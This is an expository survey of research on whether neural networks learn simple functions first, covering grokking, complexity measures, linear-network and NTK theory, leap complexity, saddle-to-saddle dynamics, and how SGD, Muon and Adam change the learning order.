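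Belrose and colleagues also generated images that matched the averages and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, yet networks classified them well early in training and then got worse. This is better evidence than a rising curve, because a network that improved at everything would not lose an ability. Language models showed a similar fall and rise in loss on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. Their loss fell again later, when they learned to pick up such frequencies from the text they were given. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that models trained to remove noise from images also use low-order statistics first.

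*Position* offers another explanation for these findings. Networks may favour whatever patterns occur disproportionately often in the training data, and in natural data those may happen to be the ones that low-order statistics capture. One could test this with artificial data in which a high-order pattern is common and a low-order one is rare.

### Networks that memorize before they find the rule

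In all of these experiments, networks become more complex as they train, at least by the measure used. The best-known exception to this pattern is *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network quickly fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. It starts to get the new ones right only much later, often after many times more training steps than it needed to fit the training examples.

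The usual tasks are sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 20% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums a + b of the numbers 0 to 112. Listing the answers to those 2,554 or so sums takes about 17,400 bits, since each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits. The rule "add, and subtract 113 if the result is over 112" takes far fewer bits in any ordinary programming language. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) makes the general point that the complexity of memorizing grows with the number of training examples, while that of the rule stays constant. The network memorizes answers before it learns the rule, so by description length it learns the more complex solution first.

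This argument depends on the network storing something like a list. To check whether it does, DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of the network itself during training. Most of the parameter file is noise left over from the random start, so instead of compressing it directly, they looked for the roughest copy of the network that still had nearly the same loss on the training data. They replaced weight matrices with lower-rank ones, rounded the remaining numbers, and accepted a copy if its loss stayed within a set tolerance. The complexity is the size of the smallest accepted copy after compression with an ordinary program.

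This size rose while the network memorized, peaked around the time it had fitted the training set, and fell as it began to generalize. The pattern appeared for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and at several tolerances. The size stayed large in networks trained without regularization, which never generalized.

The rise and fall is visible only with a good enough measure. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the parameters directly, the curve was nearly flat. When they only rounded the numbers, the sizes were about twice as large as with their finer measure, and the pattern disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters. They had reason to prefer the finer measure whatever the result, because a smaller file gives a tighter upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. But their own training method also penalizes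 high rank directly, and their measure takes advantage of low rank, so the penalty itself causes some of the fall in networks trained that way. The penalty doesn't depend on test accuracy, though, so the fact that size fell just as test accuracy rose is still evidence.

### Other measures of the same transition

Several groups have tracked complexity during training with other measures. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses the linear mapping number, a generalized count of the different linear maps that a network applies to its inputs. This number fell steadily between memorization and generalization on three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations, and bitwise XOR. On XOR, it rose briefly after the network generalized. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) finds that a geometric and an algorithmic measure drop together at the transition to generalization.

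*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson et al., 2026) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's parameters by rounding them to a few bits, cutting the resulting grids of zeros and ones into small blocks, and looking up how often small computer programs produce each block. In the paper's run on arithmetic modulo 97, the network fitted the training set within a few passes, and its validation loss reached zero after about 1,000. The estimated complexity stayed high until that point, then fell and kept falling.

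This measure agrees with that of DeMoss and colleagues about the end of training but not about the beginning. Random parameters have no structure to compress, so this measure rates an untrained network about as complex as a network can be, and training will almost inevitably lower that rating. DeMoss and colleagues first remove any detail that doesn't affect the loss, so their measure rates an untrained network as simple. Their choice is better for evaluating the claim that networks learn simple functions first, because an untrained network can have very irregular parameters and still compute a nearly constant function.

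Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure complexity from the network's outputs rather than its parameters. They move in a straight line from one data point to another, record how the output changes, and fit a polynomial to it. The function's effective degree is the sum of the degrees of the polynomial's terms, each weighted by the size of its coefficient, averaged over many lines. An output that changes at a constant rate has a low effective degree, and one that oscillates has a high one. They report that effective degree also tracks the delayed transition on division modulo 97.

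None of these curves shows that becoming simpler causes a network to generalize. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes continuing to train a network with different amounts of weight decay after it had generalized on a task with nested brackets. Without weight decay, the parameters became less compressed, but the network stayed accurate. Weight decay seems to have driven the compression, and the network could keep the rule without staying as compressed.

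Weight decay may not be necessary for grokking. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularized networks all failed to generalize, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalization still occurs without weight decay. In that model, regularization either changes the length of the delay or prevents the learner from reaching the target accuracy.

### What the order-based definition implies about grokking

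Let g be the function a network computes just after it has memorized the training sums, and let h be addition itself. The network reaches g long before h, so by the order-based definition g is simpler than h for this learner. Someone who holds that definition can accept this, but then simplicity in this sense no longer helps to explain generalization, because g does badly on new sums while h gets them right.

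The definition also makes g hard to place in the order. The training sums fix g on only 20% of the inputs. On the other 80%, networks with different random starts probably give different wrong answers, and a different set of training sums would mean a different g. Early in training, these networks reliably learn a function that fits the training data, but not necessarily g. The definition needs a step at which the learner reaches a particular function, and for g that step may exist in only one run.

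The step at which the network learns h varies a great deal too. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured it in 384 configurations of a small network and fitted the formula

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the network's width, D the amount of training data, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the wait to about a quarter, and ten times as much weight decay cuts it to somewhat less than a quarter. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation.

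A network can learn a function under some training settings and never learn it under others. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, all with the same 368 training sums and 161 held-out sums, but with different combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run, the network passed 90% accuracy on the held-out sums at step 8,300. In another, with a lower learning rate and less weight decay, it memorized the training sums but did not go on to generalize. In a third, with much stronger weight decay, it reached 95% accuracy on the training sums and then fell back to 20%. The function and its description length are the same in all of these runs, but under the order-based definition, its complexity depends on the learning rate and weight decay that the experimenter picks.

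Grokking is a clear counterexample to "simple first" if simplicity means description length, but a much weaker one if it means low sensitivity. Addition modulo 113 is like XOR, which is addition modulo 2, in that changing either number always changes the answer. In a table of arbitrary answers, changing one number changes the answer 112 times out of 113. Measured by sensitivity, then, the rule is no simpler than a random table, and a network that learns the rule late has not learned a more complex function before a simpler one. Description length and sensitivity disagree about parity in the same way.

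Description length may not predict learning order, because a function with a short description can still be hard to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study this in sparse parity, where the label is the parity of k bits out of D and the network must discover which k. They measure a network's *effective width*, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden neurons to a given accuracy. Once the k bits are known, a few neurons are enough to compute the parity, however large D is. To find the bits from noisy gradients, a network needs either a much larger effective width or much more time.

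For k = 3, the theory predicts that effective width summed over all training steps must grow roughly as D². Experiments with D between 5 and 11 were consistent with this. Increasing D from 11 to 100 would slightly more than double the description length needed to specify the right three bits, from 7.4 to 17.3 bits. If the D² growth continued that far, the summed effective width needed to discover them would rise about 83-fold.

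Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that not every network becomes complex before it becomes simple. Changes in effective width during training depended strongly on the scale of the starting weights, and networks that started with small weights showed little or no temporary rise. These networks may have compensated for their low width by training for longer.

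## Theories that predict the learning order before training

Researchers who measure complexity during training learn the order only after the network has followed it. Some theories instead compute the order in advance from the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Training the network can then prove the computed order wrong, so the claim that networks learn simple functions first becomes testable instead of true by definition. But the functions a theory puts first need not be simple. In the best-understood cases, a strength or a speed determines the order, and connecting that quantity with complexity requires a separate argument.

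### One component at a time

A two-layer linear network learns the strongest component of its target first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in a classic paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, by working out the network's training exactly. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices, and training reduces the squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the data affect training only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength s, its singular value.

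One example is a task with two inputs and two outputs, y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂, where each input has a variance of 1. One component links x₁ to y₁ with s = 4, and the other links x₂ to y₂ with s = 1.

Suppose each component has its own path through the hidden layer, with a weight a going in and a weight b coming out. The network's version of the component then has strength u = ab. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

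da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The strength grows exponentially at rate 2s while it is small, and levels off at s. The time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to u is

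t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The table applies this formula to the two components when both start at one millionth.

| Share of final strength reached | Time for s = 4 | Time for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.33 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 99% | 2.47 | 9.21 |

The weak component takes about 3.6 times as long as the strong one to reach half its final strength. The ratio approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks, which is why people say learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. At time 2.47, when the strong component is almost complete, the weak one has reached only 0.014% of its final strength. From then until about 4.61, the loss barely changes and the network's output is very close to y₁ = 4x₁, y₂ = 0.

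The independent measure of simplicity here is rank, the number of components with non-zero strength. In this run, the approximate rank rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2.

The learning order depends on the setup. If the weak component started at 0.03 and the strong one at a millionth, the weak one would come first. If both had the same strength and the same start, the rank would jump from 0 to 2. Without the hidden layer, each component would follow du/dt = s − u and reach half its strength at time 0.69, regardless of s. The network could still compute the same functions, but it would learn all the components at the same pace. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports that changing the optimizer to a simplified form of Muon makes all components grow together, so the weak ones finish first.

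Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula where its assumptions fail. They trained networks to associate 32 items with 1,000 features each, starting from small random weights, so that the components could interfere with each other. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for these linear networks and for networks with a tanh nonlinearity. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

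### Strength and simplicity

The growth in rank shows that the network learns one component at a time, but a network that learned the weak component first would also go from rank 0 to 1 to 2. The network learns the stronger component first, and strength depends on the units of measurement. Recording y₂ in units one sixteenth the size would change the task to y₂ = 16x₂, and the network would then learn that component first, although the relation between x₂ and y₂ would be no simpler.

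Because the strongest components come first, the function at each plateau also has the smallest error among all functions of that rank. Training therefore resembles a search that finds the best function of rank 1 before moving to rank 2. Under the stated conditions, this is a bias toward simplicity, with simplicity defined by rank rather than by learning order.

### Very wide networks

Another calculation applies to very wide networks. It starts from the effect that a training step on one example has on the output for another. To first order, this effect is proportional to K(x, x′), the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the parameters. The function K is the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, the list e of errors on the training examples changes at the rate

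de/dt = −ηKe

where K now stands for the matrix of its values on the training examples. Normally K changes as the parameters do. As the width goes to infinity, however, the parameters need to move so little that K stays constant, and the equation has an exact solution. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that K only rescales, each by its own eigenvalue λᵢ. As Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, set out, the error along the i-th pattern decays as

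eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt)

Suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 0, and the network initially outputs 0 for both. Let K be 2.5 between each example and itself, and 1.5 between the two. The pattern in which the two errors are equal has eigenvalue 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and the pattern in which they are opposite has eigenvalue 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. With η = 1, the outputs at time 0.5 are about 0.63 and 0.24. The second output has moved away from its correct value of 0 because the network learns the average of the two labels four times as fast as the difference between them.

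The statement that networks learn patterns with large eigenvalues first is nearly true by definition, because ηλᵢ is the speed at which the network learns pattern i. It resembles the order-based definition, with speed in place of order, but adds a little to it because one can compute the kernel K from the starting weights. If K stays fixed, the speeds at the first step hold for the whole run, but they don't for networks whose kernel changes during training.

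### Which functions have large eigenvalues

A useful prediction has to specify which functions have large eigenvalues for given data and a given architecture. The best-known prediction, called spectral bias, is that low-frequency functions do. Lim and colleagues use the same name for the much weaker claim that functions with large eigenvalues are learned first. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines the term broadly enough to cover both claims. Under its definition, the network's error is split into the eigenfunctions of "a suitable" operator, and the lower-frequency parts decay faster. This must hold for very wide networks if the operator is the network's own kernel and "frequency" just means position in the list of eigenvalues, but it could be false if the eigenfunctions are ordinary waves.

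*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) tested the version with ordinary waves. A six-layer network was trained on 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with a target that was the sum of ten sine waves of frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, and did so again in a second version where the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. Because the network fitted the weakest wave first in the second version, the result rules out the explanation that worked for linear networks.

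Rahaman and colleagues also added noise to labels for handwritten digits. To define frequency on images, they used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity that they could compute without the network. The network fitted the true labels by about the 200th step and the high-frequency noise later. Their mathematical argument is weaker than these experiments. For networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones, they derived an upper limit on how fast the component of frequency k can change, and this limit falls as k rises. But an upper limit for high frequencies doesn't guarantee that low frequencies change faster.

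Spectral bias fails for some architectures. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms cannot represent certain low-frequency functions. Each ReLU unit computes (z + |z|)/2, where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. When the inputs lie on a circle, z is a wave of frequency 1, and |z| contains only even frequencies because it takes the same value at opposite points. Such a network can therefore learn a wave of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3.

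The data also affect the order. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated surface within the space of possible inputs. Lim and colleagues give a formula for the eigenvalues of a linear network whose data form clusters. Suppose 95% of the examples form a cluster centred one unit from the origin, and the other 5% form a cluster centred one unit from the origin in a perpendicular direction. If the variance within each cluster is 0.1 in every direction, the eigenvalues for the two directions are 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The network therefore learns seven times as fast along the first direction as along the second. Both directions define linear functions, so the difference in speed comes from how common each cluster is.

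Lim and colleagues use this to explain shortcuts such as the water in the background of most waterbird photographs. They define a feature's availability as how closely it matches the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and report that shortcut features in real image collections have lower predictivity but higher availability. This makes availability calculable, but because the eigenvalues are learning speeds, a highly available feature is still one that the network is set to learn quickly.

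Low frequency is also an imperfect guide to generalization. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Spectral Bias in Practice*, 2021). But changes to training that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near each class's examples.

### Leap complexity

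The kernel calculation assumes that a network's features do not change during training. When they can change, learning one part of a target can make another part easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure of complexity that accounts for this.

Suppose the input is d variables, each +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. Any such target is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of some of the variables. For any order of the terms, we can count how many new variables each term introduces. The largest count is the leap for that order, and the leap complexity of the target is the smallest leap over all orders.

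In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one new variable if the terms are taken in the order written. Starting with x₁x₂x₃ would add all three at once, but leap complexity is based on the best order, so it is 1. The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap complexity of 3, because its only term introduces three variables at once.

The difference matters because the initial gradient gives a weaker signal for products of more variables. For a product of k variables, the part of the gradient that points towards the right variables is about d^(−(k−1)/2) in size. With d = 100, that is about 1 for x₁ but only 1/100 for x₁x₂x₃. In the sum, the network can find x₁ first, which leaves only one unknown variable in x₁x₂. Finding x₂ then leaves only one in x₁x₂x₃. With the product alone, the network has to find all three variables at once.

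Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps when each step uses a new example. Each step computes a gradient in d dimensions, so the total computation is about d^max(Leap, 2). They contrast this with kernel methods, which need at least about d^D examples, where D is the number of variables in the largest term. The table gives values for d = 100.

| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Total computation | Examples for a kernel method |
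|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures describe how training time grows with d and leave out constants, which can be large. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the three-term sum with d = 50, it found the right variables within 5,000 steps of 100 examples each, whereas the formula without constants gives 50 steps.

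Leap complexity and mean frequency can rank two functions in opposite orders. The six-term sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ has a mean frequency of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, compared with 3 for the product x₁x₂x₃, so the sum is more complex by frequency. But the sum has a leap of 1 and the product has a leap of 3, so Abbe and colleagues predict that networks will learn the sum much sooner when d is large.

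Another experiment tested the order within a single run. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables, with d = 100 input variables in total. The network learned the terms in that order, with a long plateau in the loss before each new product.

Only some cases of the conjecture have proofs. Earlier work had proved that two-layer networks in a particular wide limit can learn the three-term sum in a number of steps proportional to d. Abbe and colleagues prove the conjectured growth for a single product, up to logarithmic factors, but for inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of ±1. Their proof also modifies SGD so that it trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of the first layer's weights. Under the same modifications, they prove that the network finds the right variables for sums of nested products in which every term introduces at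 least two new variables. The general statement for ±1 inputs, which includes the 10,000 steps in the table, is a conjecture.

### Whether a measure built for gradient descent is circular

Leap complexity avoids the circularity of the order-based definition because it depends only on the target's formula, even though Abbe and colleagues designed it to predict how long gradient descent takes. It predicts how training time grows with d. If networks learned x₁x₂x₃ in a number of steps proportional to d, the leap of x₁x₂x₃ would still be 3, and the conjecture would be false. The same result would not contradict the order-based definition, because x₁x₂x₃ would then count as simpler.

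The measure also leaves less room for adjustment than a choice among logical languages does, because a given target on ±1 inputs has only one leap value. Still, the theory has been adjusted somewhat to fit results. Networks take longer to learn the target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ than its leap of 1 suggests, because its three variables play identical roles and are hard to distinguish in training. Abbe and colleagues therefore exclude a set of exceptional coefficients, which is so small that randomly chosen coefficients would almost never fall in it.

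One suggestion for bell-curve inputs is to change the measure, because rotating the coordinates doesn't change the distribution of such data but can change the leap. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂, each divided by √2. The same target is then √2u₁ + ½u₁² − ½u₂², which has a leap of 2 because u₂ appears only as a square. The revised measure takes the largest leap over all rotations. As with the choice of a logical language, this revision is fair only if the new measure also predicts cases that weren't used to design it.

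Leap complexity is harder to justify as a measure of simplicity. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a lower leap than x₁x₂x₃ but takes more symbols to write. Leap also doesn't measure how hard a target is for every learner. Abbe and colleagues cite a specialized algorithm that can learn polynomials that depend on a few directions of normally distributed inputs from roughly d examples, whatever the polynomials' leap. The factual claim that gradient descent learns low-leap functions sooner has good support. Calling those functions "simple" adds to that claim only if low leap correlates with something else that people mean by simplicity, such as short descriptions or good generalization.

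### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

Saddle points cause the plateaus in these examples. A saddle point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss would still fall in some direction. In the linear example, setting all the weights to zero gives a saddle point, and so does learning y₁ = 4x₁ while ignoring y₂. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle point and speeds up after leaving it. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that many architectures learn by moving from one saddle point to the next, each corresponding to a more complex function than the last.

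The argument has three parts. First, wide networks contain the stopping points of narrow ones. If a network with one hidden unit has reached the lowest loss it can, its gradient is zero, and in many architectures adding a second unit with all its weights at zero changes neither the function nor the gradient. Second, a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one while it trains. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. Third, training from small weights tends to keep the network close to a state where it behaves like a narrower one, so it starts using one or a few more units at each stage.

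A function is simple in this sense if the architecture can express it with few units. What counts as a unit, and so what grows during training, depends on the architecture.

| Architecture | Unit | What grows in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | hidden neuron | rank |
| ReLU, fully connected | hidden neuron | number of kinks where straight pieces of the function meet |
| Convolutional | kernel, a small filter applied across the whole image | number of kernels |
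| Self-attention | attention head, which decides how to combine items in the input | number of heads |

Units can come into use at different times because of the data, as in linear networks, where components with larger singular values grow faster. They can also do so because of the starting weights, as in linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers. The equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), gives a rough idea of how starting weights have this effect. A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.083, so a lead of about 11% has grown to a factor of twelve. The number of units in use can therefore grow by one at a time in every run, even if chance decides which unit comes next.

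Zhang and colleagues derived predictions from this difference. Adding units should shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest starting values will then lie closer together, but should make little difference in linear networks. Making all the singular values equal should remove every plateau after the first in linear networks, but only shorten those plateaus in self-attention. Simulations agreed with all of these predictions, none of which would follow from a theory that only called each new stage "more complex".

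The theory's assumptions are restrictive. It treats training as gradient flow, and its analysis of how networks move between saddle points is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. For deeper networks and other units, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. Large random starting weights generally prevent the stages, and networks of tanh units probably don't have them in general even when the weights start small.

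Under this theory, which functions count as simple can also depend on the architecture. A network whose units square their inputs can express x² with one unit, while a ReLU network can only approximate it and needs more kinks for a closer approximation. If each network first learned the functions that need the fewest of its own units, both would have a simplicity bias in this sense, but they could learn the same two functions in opposite orders. The measure works like description length in a language determined by the architecture. We can apply it without training the network, but it doesn't give a ranking of functions that holds for all learners.

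The right measure may also change with depth. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that when a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle point by the fastest route, the weights in its later layers are close to rank 1, while some early layers may have a higher rank. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of values that can carry all the information the function needs, grows in steps. Bottleneck rank can't distinguish between single-output tasks such as parity and copying one bit, which both have a rank of 1 because a single-output function can pass its own output through the bottleneck.

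Some networks learn several parts of a target together, even from small weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study deep networks with smooth units and a single output, where the target is a sum of several nonlinear features. All the contributing features leave the first saddle point together, in proportions that one can calculate before training from the target and the data. The escape time is inversely proportional to Γ, the overall strength of the correlation between the inputs and the label. It also depends on how many layers start with small weights. If those weights have a scale of 0.01, going from three such layers to four makes the escape take roughly 100 times as long for the same target. The theory requires Γ to be greater than zero, which excludes parity on two or more bits, because no single bit is correlated with the label.

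## Changing the optimizer or the data

These theories describe gradient descent, but developers rarely use its plain form to train large models. Most use Adam, and some now use Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek chose for its V4 language model. If simple functions are defined as those learned first, changing the optimizer or the scale of the data can change which functions are simple. The functions themselves stay the same, so these changes help separate their effect on the learning order from that of the rest of the setup.

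### The same two components under Muon

Muon works on whole weight matrices. Gradient descent changes a matrix W by a multiple of its gradient G, whose singular value decomposition is USVᵀ. U and V give the directions of the change, and S gives its size in each direction. Muon discards S and changes W by a multiple of UVᵀ, so the change has the same size in every direction. It approximates UVᵀ because an exact decomposition at every step would take too long. It also averages the gradient over recent steps. Spectral gradient descent is an idealized version of Muon, with an exact decomposition and no averaging.

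Take again the linear network with the target y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂, whose components have strengths 4 and 1. Under gradient descent, the strong component is almost complete before the weak one has visibly started. *To Use or not to Use Muon* works out the corresponding result for spectral gradient descent from very small starting weights. Each component still has a weight going in and a weight coming out, but now both weights grow at a constant rate of 1 until their product reaches s. At time t each weight equals t, so the component's strength is

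u(t) = min(t², s)

Both components grow together until time 1, when the weak one finishes. The strong one keeps growing until time 2. In general, a component takes time √s to finish.

| | Gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to half strength, s = 4 | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Time to half strength, s = 1 | 6.91 | 0.71 |
| Function when one component is complete | y₁ ≈ 4x₁, y₂ ≈ 0 | y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ |
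| Rank at that point | about 1 | 2 |

(The two optimizers take steps of different kinds, so times are comparable only within a column.)

By the order-based definition, the strong component is simpler for gradient descent and the weak one is simpler for spectral gradient descent, even though the data, architecture and starting weights are the same. This reversal depends on measuring each component's strength relative to its final value. If a component instead counted as learned once its strength reached 0.5, spectral gradient descent would learn both at time 0.71.

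The two optimizers differ when simplicity is measured by rank. Gradient descent passes close to a function of rank 1 on its way to rank 2, while spectral gradient descent has both components from the start, so it shows no bias towards low or high rank. "The network learns simple functions first" is therefore true of both optimizers if simple means early, but only of gradient descent if simple means low rank. The same paper proves a similar result for linear self-attention, where gradient descent brings the attention heads into use one by one and spectral gradient descent trains them all at once.

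### A digit and a bright pixel

The paper also tested the full version of Muon on a small convolutional network. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so either feature was enough to predict every label. To see which one a network used, the experimenters tested it on images where the two conflicted, such as a 5 with the pixel in the position for a 4.

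The network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the network trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The SGD network still mostly followed the digit after 100 passes through the data, ten times the usual number. Throughout training, a linear classifier could read either feature from the last hidden layer of both networks, so both networks represented both features but differed in which one they used. Applying the order-based definition here therefore requires deciding whether learning a feature means representing it or using it.

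On digits shown without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon when the pixel had been faint in training, and less accurate when it had been very bright. The proposed explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which is the digit at low brightness and the pixel at high brightness, while Muon learns both at a similar pace. A similar crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, and in that setting brighter pixels also hurt SGD more than Adam.

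*To Use or not to Use Muon* calls SGD's behaviour a simplicity bias. But at the standard brightness, SGD preferred the handwriting feature, which most independent measures would rank as more complex. A rule that checks ten pixel positions is far shorter than any rule for recognizing handwriting, and its length doesn't depend on how bright the pixels are. SGD's preference in this experiment therefore depends on how strong a feature is, not on how long its description is.

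### When learning one thing at a time helps

Losing the bias towards low rank can harm generalization. In another of the paper's experiments, a linear network received one of four numbers through one of seven input layers and had to produce the matching vector through one of seven output layers. All signals passed through the same middle layers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output layers. A network could solve the task by learning one shared representation of the four numbers or by memorizing each combination separately.

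The networks trained with SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the 35 combinations left out of training, and its main hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The spectral gradient descent network failed on most of those combinations, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank.

A similar experiment with a small transformer gave less stable results. The transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size (1, 4, 7, 2 and so on for steps of 3). Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 but not −2. With SGD, the transformer predicted steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but with Muon or Adam it did not. SGD's success disappeared when the experimenters changed the loss function, normalized the activations, added feedforward layers or reduced the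 rank of the attention heads.

One experiment suggests that gradual learning itself helped. A variant of Adam did better on the unseen step when the experimenters let the weights start changing a few at a time, although the result depended heavily on the learning rate. Introducing the training sequences gradually did not help Muon.

### Adam finds a bent boundary

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradient usually is. Without the averaging over past steps, it becomes sign descent, in which every parameter moves by the same fixed amount regardless of its gradient's size. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam and sign descent with gradient descent on points in a plane.

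In one of their examples, the negative points form a cluster around (−0.375, 0), and the positive points form two clusters around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster, but the straight line x₁ = 0 does almost as well. A two-layer network learned the straight line when trained with gradient descent and a bent boundary close to the best one when trained with Adam.

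Vasudeva and colleagues prove this difference for sign descent, assuming unlimited data and a simplified loss. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit learns to respond only to x₁. Sign descent takes steps of the same size for x₁ and x₂, even though the gradient for x₂ is smaller, so some units learn to respond to both coordinates and the boundary becomes 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. This boundary misclassifies about 0.07% of the points, compared with about 0.62% for the straight line. The difference matches the gap of 0.55 percentage points that they measured between Adam and gradient descent. With finite training sets and a standard loss, the gap ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

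Here simplicity can be measured independently of what gradient descent learns, by counting a boundary's linear pieces. The straight boundary has one piece and the bent one has two, so the straight boundary is simpler. Gradient descent tends to learn the straight boundary, while Adam has a weaker tendency to do so, or none.

The evidence from images is harder to interpret. In one task, a network had to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, and a small coloured patch in the corner also gave the answer. When the patches in the test images had the wrong colours, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly and one trained with Adam 86%. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, and the Adam network on 84%. Vasudeva and colleagues take this as a sign that Adam's boundary is more complex.

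But to agree that often with both networks, the linear classifier must have been right on 70% to 71% of the images. In a two-label task, a network with 86% accuracy can agree with such a classifier on at most about 85% of images, so the Adam network agreed with it nearly as often as its accuracy allowed. A linear classifier that ignored the patch might have agreed with the Adam network much more often.

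### Learned first but not kept

Most of these experiments examine networks after training. Vasudeva and colleagues instead tracked the order of learning in a task with 50 bits, where the label is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₈ and so depends on only eight of them. Another bit agreed with the label on 90% of the training examples. Copying that bit is simpler, by any of the usual measures, than computing the true rule.

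Both optimizers learned to use the single bit early. SGD then learned part of the true rule but kept relying on the bit, while Adam largely stopped relying on it as it learned the rule. At a similar training loss, accuracy on new data was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam. With other starting weights, the gap narrowed to as little as two percentage points.

On this task, switching the optimizer changed what the network retained but not the order in which it learned. Under a definition of simplicity based only on that order, the two optimizers would have the same bias, even though they produced quite different functions.

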